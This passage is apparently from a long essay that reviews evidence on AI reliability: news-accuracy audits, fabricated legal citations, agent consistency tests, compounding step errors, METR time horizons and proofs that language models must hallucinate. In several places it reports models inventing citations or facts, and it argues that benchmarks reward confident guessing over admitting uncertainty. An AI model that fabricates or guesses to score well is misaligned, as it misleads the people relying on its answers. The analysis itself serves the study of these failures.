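The largest audit of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing.

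They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. This figure covers much more than false statements, though people have often treated it as an error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, including some with no sources. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20 percent.

Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly with sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 percent. In one case, Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact. Its link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Even with access to the web, Gemini failed at grounding, the connection between a statement and the source that is supposed to support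 it.

Results also varied by question. Forty-eight percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Answers about fast-moving stories and disputed judgments did worst. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions that individual broadcasters added.

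These figures have limitations. The raters worked for news organizations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their material. Nobody rated human-written summaries in the same way, so there is no baseline. The models are a year and a half old, and the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent between the BBC's two rounds of testing. The study supports the claim that people who got their news from free chatbots in mid-2025 needed to check it, but it is weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026.

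A newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found fewer dramatic failures. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods connected with the more sensitive political questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several applied rules from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent in ways a one-off test would easily miss, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

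Search engines, the alternative to chatbots, are imperfect sources too. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions built on propaganda claims. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Thirty loaded questions are a narrow test, but they cover one of the situations where people worry most that a model will go along with a falsehood.

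### Court filings and legal work

In some of the best-known failures, lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such incidents. It is good evidence that models invent citations and that some lawyers file them without looking them up.

A count of cases can't show how often this happens, because the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI is unknown. A thousand incidents would be 1 percent of 100,000 such filings but only 0.01 percent of ten million. The count also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing. It can rise because more lawyers use AI or because judges have learned to look for inventions, even while models become more accurate. In every case counted, the model invented something and the person who should have checked it failed to do so.

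Tests on a fixed set of legal tasks can measure how often a model fails, because the total number of tasks is known. A Hacker News thread on the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists Mythos 5's results on a legal benchmark for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The model met 92 percent of the grading criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 17 percent of the tasks. Both figures can be true because a task with many criteria gives the model many chances to miss one. For example, a model with a 92 percent chance of meeting each of 21 independent criteria would meet all of them about 17 percent of the time.

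A client who needs every part of a contract to be right would care about the 17 percent, while a lawyer who wants a draft to correct might reasonably care more about the 92 percent. Neither figure measures whether the missed criteria were trivial. Artificial Analysis accounts for severity in its version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. That version has 120 tasks from 24 practice areas and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion.

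### Agents on repeated tasks

Mistakes matter more with agents, because an agent can wrongly change a booking or delete a file before anyone reads about it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves an airline's customers. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random 20 percent of the time.

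Outcome consistency was low throughout, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. At that setting, a model always picks the token it ranks first, so it should produce the same text every time. But computers round off the results of long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. Occasionally this changes which token ranks first, and the agent then takes a different route. So part of the inconsistency does not come from the random draw that the monkey comparison emphasizes.

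Most of the agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, even though asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" shouldn't make a task harder. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

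To measure calibration, the researchers asked each agent after it finished a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' confidence matched their success rate much better than older models' did. Discrimination, the ability to tell failures from successes, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Many of these agents were roughly right about how often they failed but not much better at identifying which tasks they had failed. The discrimination result is the more disappointing one for a user who wants to check only the doubtful cases.

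The paper's main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. "Reliability" here is a composite score that deliberately excludes accuracy, so the finding doesn't mean that agents make nearly as many mistakes as they did two years earlier. A third of the score's consistency component measures whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and another third measures whether its costs stay steady. An auditor may care about both, but a customer who gets the correct refund has no reason to care which database the agent consulted first. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

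The benchmarks contain errors too, so some reported model errors are actually benchmark errors. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because they had faults such as wrong answer keys. On the remaining tasks, the agents were more accurate and also looked better calibrated, since a confident, correct agent appears overconfident when its answer is marked wrong.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

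Figures from daily work cover a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks for the company's own staff without human help. Between August and mid-October, the estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An overall success rate for "AI agents" would therefore be a poor estimate for either task.

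The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. It could understate that improvement if people now delegate harder work.

An unaided success rate also differs from an accuracy rate, because when an agent needed help, someone presumably noticed, and the final result may have been fine. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. These agents were useful but not reliable enough to leave alone, so they don't fit a simple division into reliable and unreliable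 systems.

### How much testing a claim of reliability needs

The strongest conclusion is that no model is reliable on any task without a checker. A single counterexample would refute it, but establishing one would take many trials. If a system's true error rate is p, its chance of making no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out an error rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3/p flawless trials. An error rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials, and the rate of one in 100,000 that the strictest industrial safety level requires would take about 300,000.

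Few published tests come near this. A perfect score on all 130 runs of the cleaned-up τ-bench would still be compatible with an error rate above 2 percent, even if repeated runs of the same task were independent. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. This is encouraging because models used to make up biographical details freely, but the test covered only one person.

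Test makers also look for questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. High error rates on hard tasks therefore don't support the strongest conclusion, that models are unreliable on every task. That conclusion is most likely to be wrong about easy, routine tasks, but benchmarks provide the least evidence about those, so the tests described here aren't suited to refuting it.

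They do support the weakest conclusion, that today's systems need checking on many tasks. If a model gets 22 percent of difficult factual questions wrong, its answers should be checked against a second source when they matter. How much checking is enough also depends on how the output is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

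The modest conclusion is about guarantees, so these error rates don't affect it. They are more relevant to Nazaryan's prediction that AI will need ever more human oversight. The BBC's repeated audit and OpenAI's figures both suggest that comparable work needs less correction than before, but neither measures total oversight, which could still grow if people give the systems more to do.

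## Whether small errors accumulate over long outputs

A model that answers 99 out of 100 short questions correctly can still be very unreliable on long tasks. A proof, a large program or a series of bookings made by an agent consists of many steps, and a mistake in one may spoil everything after it. The second premise of the typing-monkey argument is the general claim that each step can go wrong and errors accumulate.

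If each of n steps fails with probability e, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance that the whole comes out right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes how small errors accumulate in mathematical proofs. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will produce a correct 1,000-step proof about 0.004 percent of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts.

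Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula against language models in general. His slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023 include one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time, so each token counts as a step, and e is the chance that a token takes the answer permanently outside the set of correct ones. If e is 1 percent, a 500-token page would be correct less than 1 percent of the time.

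The token version is hard to reconcile with what models do. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens of working on a hard problem and reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time. Then e can be only about two in a million. Either the model almost never makes a mistake, which doesn't match what such working looks like, or it makes mistakes and recovers from them.

The formula also has a more encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, adopt assumptions similar to LeCun's and solve for length instead. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is about

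ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that is 99 percent accurate on each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has the same chance of completing 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

### Four assumptions

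The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, that the model never recovers from an error, and that every step is essential. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the model may then be more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

Errors may cluster in some tasks. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and gets 10 percent of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1 percent, the same as in Kontorovich's example, but it completes 90 percent of its 1,000-step tasks correctly. The error rate may also rise during an output if the model handles long texts poorly, or fall if the hard decisions come early.

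Correcting errors along the way can greatly improve a model's reliability over long outputs. If the model corrects 99 percent of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from one in 100 steps to one in 10,000, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps rises to 90 percent. This depends on how well the model can check its own work and how rarely it introduces new errors in the process. If checking also spoils one correct step in 1,000, the chance of success falls to 34 percent.

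Voting is another way to remove errors. If three independent attempts vote on each step, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3e²(1 − e) + e³

or about 0.0003 when e is 1 percent.

Whether every step must be right depends on the work. Kontorovich himself points out that a poem can survive one badly chosen word, while a single error in a proof can make everything after it meaningless. Most work is somewhere in between. For example, a program with a bug in a feature nobody uses may still work well enough.

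| Change to the 1,000-step example | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| Only 100 of the steps matter | 37% |
| The model repairs 90 percent of its errors | 37% |
| Three independent attempts vote on each step | 74% |
| The model repairs 99 percent of its errors | 90% |
| Five independent attempts vote on each step | 99% |

A single attempt at a step is 99 percent accurate in every row, so that figure alone can't predict how a long task will go. Kontorovich also concedes that the limits may be temporary, since systems that struggle with 100-step arguments today may later handle 1,000 steps. He separately objects that mathematicians would still have to check everything if the error rate were anything above zero.

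### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues directly tested whether the error rate stays constant. Their task required no planning or outside knowledge, so only its length could make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

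All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. With a constant error rate of 1 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, and this accuracy fell over successive turns.

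Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because the models imitated their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to control the rate of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, though very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed close to perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may be more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text is full of them.

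For these models, the formula is too optimistic, because one error raises the chance of the next. But the effect disappeared in the thinking versions of Qwen3, which are trained to write out working before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had directed these models toward getting the task right, or that writing fresh working each turn made them less dependent on earlier answers. Their working never referred back to those answers. Removing the history also helped the models that did not think first. Telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

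The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could sum with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not sum more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one lasting error in 10,000 steps. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues warn that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks.

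### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, treated the formula as a design problem. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

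Their system makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Since no call includes the long history, the model has no record of old mistakes to imitate.

The system then samples answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

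1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what the researchers saw, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three, to 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't become impossibly expensive. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and requiring a lead of three, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

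All this relies on different attempts at a step failing independently, which they didn't quite do. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that the error rate jumped to around 10 percent once a response ran past about 700 tokens, and that badly formatted responses often came from confused reasoning. The system therefore discarded overlong or badly formatted responses and asked again, which removed many of the shared errors.

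Voting also fails if the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. With p at 40 percent and a required lead of three, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. The researchers supplied the strategy and chose how to divide up the task, and every move had exactly one right answer, so votes were easy to compare. Few real tasks are this well defined. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment nevertheless refutes the claim that a process with random errors must break down over a long output. All the votes came from one model, and the system had no outside check on which moves were right.

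When the votes are taken also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting among finished answers only slightly lengthened the tasks models could do. By the time an answer is finished, the attempt has had many chances to go wrong. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

### Time horizons and half-lives

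Most evidence about longer and more realistic work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a one-hour horizon has about a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the agent takes.

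Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted these curves about as well as METR's. It assumes an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes as the steps, and it gives each agent a half-life. If an agent succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts, from about half at 1.5 hours to just above 20 percent at 12 hours.

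In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. He explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a more flexible fit to METR's data had convinced him that agents' failure rates fall over the course of a task. If he is right, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second, and errors accumulate more slowly than the formula implies.

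The curves can't establish this, however. Suppose an agent has a constant 10 percent chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and a constant 50 percent chance on the other half. The failure rate among the remaining tasks would still fall from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 in the second and 19 in the third, because more and more of those tasks would be easy ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the usual shape are compatible with a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task. Ord had raised the same worry in a footnote to his original paper.

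Zhao gets around the problem by comparing repeated runs. If the failure rate within a task is constant, completing a one-hour task twice should be as hard as completing a comparable two-hour task once. If the rate falls during the task, the two-hour task should be easier, and if it rises, the two one-hour runs should be easier. None of the main analyses of METR's published data gave clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models pointed toward a rising rate. In the newer release, a rising rate was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models once Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

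These results rest on assumptions that the data can't test, mainly that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Two-hour tasks may instead be harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay that offers an alternative to Ord's model, treats length as a difficulty rating, like the strength of a chess opponent, and finds that this fits about as well as a chain of subtasks. On that reading, agents fail at long tasks because the tasks are hard, and errors need not accumulate.

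Some evidence suggests that task difficulty is at least part of the explanation. Zhao reports that when one of METR's agents attempted a task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Accidental slips would produce more mixed results. There are also signs that models can recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

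### From one hour to 27

Whatever the shape of the curve, horizons have grown a lot since March 2025, when the best was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with the roughly seven months that METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025. On Ord's original model, a rise from one hour to 27 means that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 1.2 percent to 0.04 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but anyone who treats e as a fixed property of language models has to explain a change of that size.

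METR's trend is more robust than its individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

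A 50 percent success rate is also far from what most people mean by reliable. Half of all attempts at tasks of that length fail, and the horizon can't be used to predict which ones will fail or how badly. Horizons at 80 percent are much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and just over an hour. If ratios like these (between 4 and 14) still apply, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent corresponds to roughly two to seven hours at 80 percent.

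Estimates of time horizons at higher success rates are largely guesswork. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence. Ord's half-life model puts the 99 percent horizon at about a seventieth of the 50 percent one. Ord later compared two other curves that fit the data about equally well, and one gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter than the other. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and they are the ones that matter most to someone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised.

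The long horizons also come from work that a machine can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. When an agent runs its code and sees it crash, it has a chance to recover, but it gets no such signal when a research idea is weak.

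### What the formula proves

One version of the formula needs none of the four assumptions. Let eᵢ be the chance that step i does damage the model will never undo, given that no earlier step has. The chance of success is then exactly

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

This holds for any process that works in steps, including a person writing a proof. LeCun's conclusion follows only if the eᵢ stay above some fixed positive level. The chance of success then approaches zero as n grows, however small that level is. But if the rate of lasting errors starts at 1 percent and falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken, the chance of success is still 93 percent after 1,000 steps and 87 percent after a million.

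The first half of the premise is true, since any step can go wrong. The second half depends on how often a system fails to repair its mistakes, which varies. Models that did not write out their working got worse as their own errors accumulated in their context. Thinking models did not, at least on sums, and a voting scheme removed nearly all the errors from a task that people had already divided into small pieces. For agents on realistic work, nobody yet knows how much of the decline with length comes from accumulated errors and how much from harder tasks. Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately planted errors, which would measure recovery directly.

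## Proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods

Several theorems appear to show that language models' error rates can't reach zero. Measured rates have fallen from one generation of models to the next, and the measurements alone don't rule out zero. If the theorems do, the third premise's claim that falsehoods are unavoidable would also hold for every future model. But the theorems define falsehood differently, and under some of them a model can avoid every error by declining to answer.

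### Writing and judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked why pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. They compared writing with a task that looks easier, judging whether a statement is valid. To write without error, a model must in effect reject every invalid statement it could have written, so models should make errors where validity is hard to judge.

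The plausible statements of some kind, such as sentences that give a person's birthday, divide into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a probability distribution p that assigns probability only to valid statements. After pretraining, the model produces each statement x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

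The test for judging is half valid statements, in the proportions of the training text, and half errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise, and err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the test it gets wrong. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of statements above the threshold in the training text and their share in the model's output. If those shares are 72 percent and 70 percent, δ is 0.02.

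The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. A wrongly accepted statement is an error that the model produces with probability above 1/|E|, while the test contains it with probability only 1/(2|E|). It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. A wrongly rejected statement is a valid one below the threshold. Statements below the threshold make up about the same share of the model's output as of the training text, with a gap of at most δ. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the model's output below the threshold must be errors.

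The result depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce its prediction error, so training should remove the gap in any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. The same bound would apply to a system that produced whole pages at once instead of one token at a time, if it matched its training text equally well.

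### The birthday example

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's. For such facts, the researchers replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, which is easier to estimate. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

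The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one example were removed from a collection, it would be new to the rest of the collection only if it had occurred once. The share of examples that occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new.

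Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. About 20 percent of further mentions from the same source would then be of people whose birthday is not in the training text. A pretrained model imitates its training text, so it gives dates for these people as often as such text does. Each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model will be wrong about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent, of the time.

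The formal version allows for bad luck in the sample. With N training examples, a singleton rate of sr, and at least m wrong answers available for each question, the theorem guarantees with 99 percent probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9 percent with a billion examples and 7.7 percent with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly otherwise. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound from the same assumptions.

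The 20 percent figure applies when users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text. They would see far fewer errors if they mostly asked about Einstein, and more if they asked about their neighbors.

### Which facts the theorem covers

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a special case, in which the model writes without a prompt and can't answer "I don't know". Their lower bound on the hallucination rate is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. One of their examples is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests words should assign such a sentence a high probability, but if a model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false.

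Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. They found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to get a fact wrong if the fact appears many times in training or follows from a rule, as arithmetic does. Titles of books and articles appear many times, because authors, publishers and indexes all repeat them. So the theorem doesn't explain why models have invented so many references, one of the failures critics mention most. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

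The general bound of 2025 also covers models that are bad at a task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. An older example is the trigram model, which chooses each word based only on the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model that must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" will be wrong at least half the time. Better models avoid such errors. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably.

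Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and errors. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records were repeated to control the share of facts seen only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. An error rate below the share of facts seen once is compatible with the theorem because the models' miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound. Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide to what should happen and did not strictly check the inequality.

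They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models. They trained four small transformer models (two T5 and two GPT-2) on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples. In the smaller T5, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent and kept accuracy on direct questions about the same. The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition, but early repetition cut their rate by 8 to 10 percent.

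Miao and Kearns think the method works by making a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it produces them more often and produces facts it has barely learned less often. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model producing a narrower range of facts. They warn that such a model could focus too heavily on the repeated facts.

### Declining to answer

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise says it doesn't know. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

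This doesn't contradict their theorem, because such a program has a large δ. The training text is full of confident statements about obscure people and contains few admissions of ignorance, so a model that often answers "I don't know" no longer matches it. Post-training can cause this mismatch. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so.

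Given the theorem, developers can build a model that imitates its training text closely and makes up some birthdays, or one that imitates the text less closely and leaves some questions unanswered. The second option is attractive only if the model can tell which answers it doesn't know, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it can.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess instead of abstaining because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday at random therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while a model that abstains earns nothing. Students have the same incentive to guess in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

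"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. The paper argues that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive either, because a search may fail and a guess still scores better than no answer.

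o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA when only right answers count, even though it gives many more wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −51 and GPT-5 mini a score of −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can then expect to score

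q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. At a threshold of 50 percent the penalty is 1 point, at 75 percent it is 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip), and at 90 percent it is 9. They want the threshold in the instructions because developers would otherwise have to guess how cautious each test wants a model to be.

Later results show that models adjust to a stated scoring rule, since they almost stopped declining to answer once Epoch AI told them that wrong guesses would not be penalized. Scores have also risen quickly on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, whose penalty matches a threshold of 50 percent. But a model can raise that score by knowing more as well as by guessing less, so the rise can't be credited to the scoring. Showing that the proposal works would require comparing models trained for penalized scores with similar models trained for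 ordinary ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It gives an elementary proof that guessing is the best strategy on most benchmarks, then infers that models keep guessing because developers try to do well on those benchmarks. Users may also prefer confident answers, which would keep models guessing even if every benchmark changed its rules.

### Errors on infinitely many questions

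*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a broader argument, based on the theory of computation. It defines a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer program could work out. It treats a language model as a program that answers questions, and defines the model as hallucinating if at every stage of its training it gets at least one question wrong.

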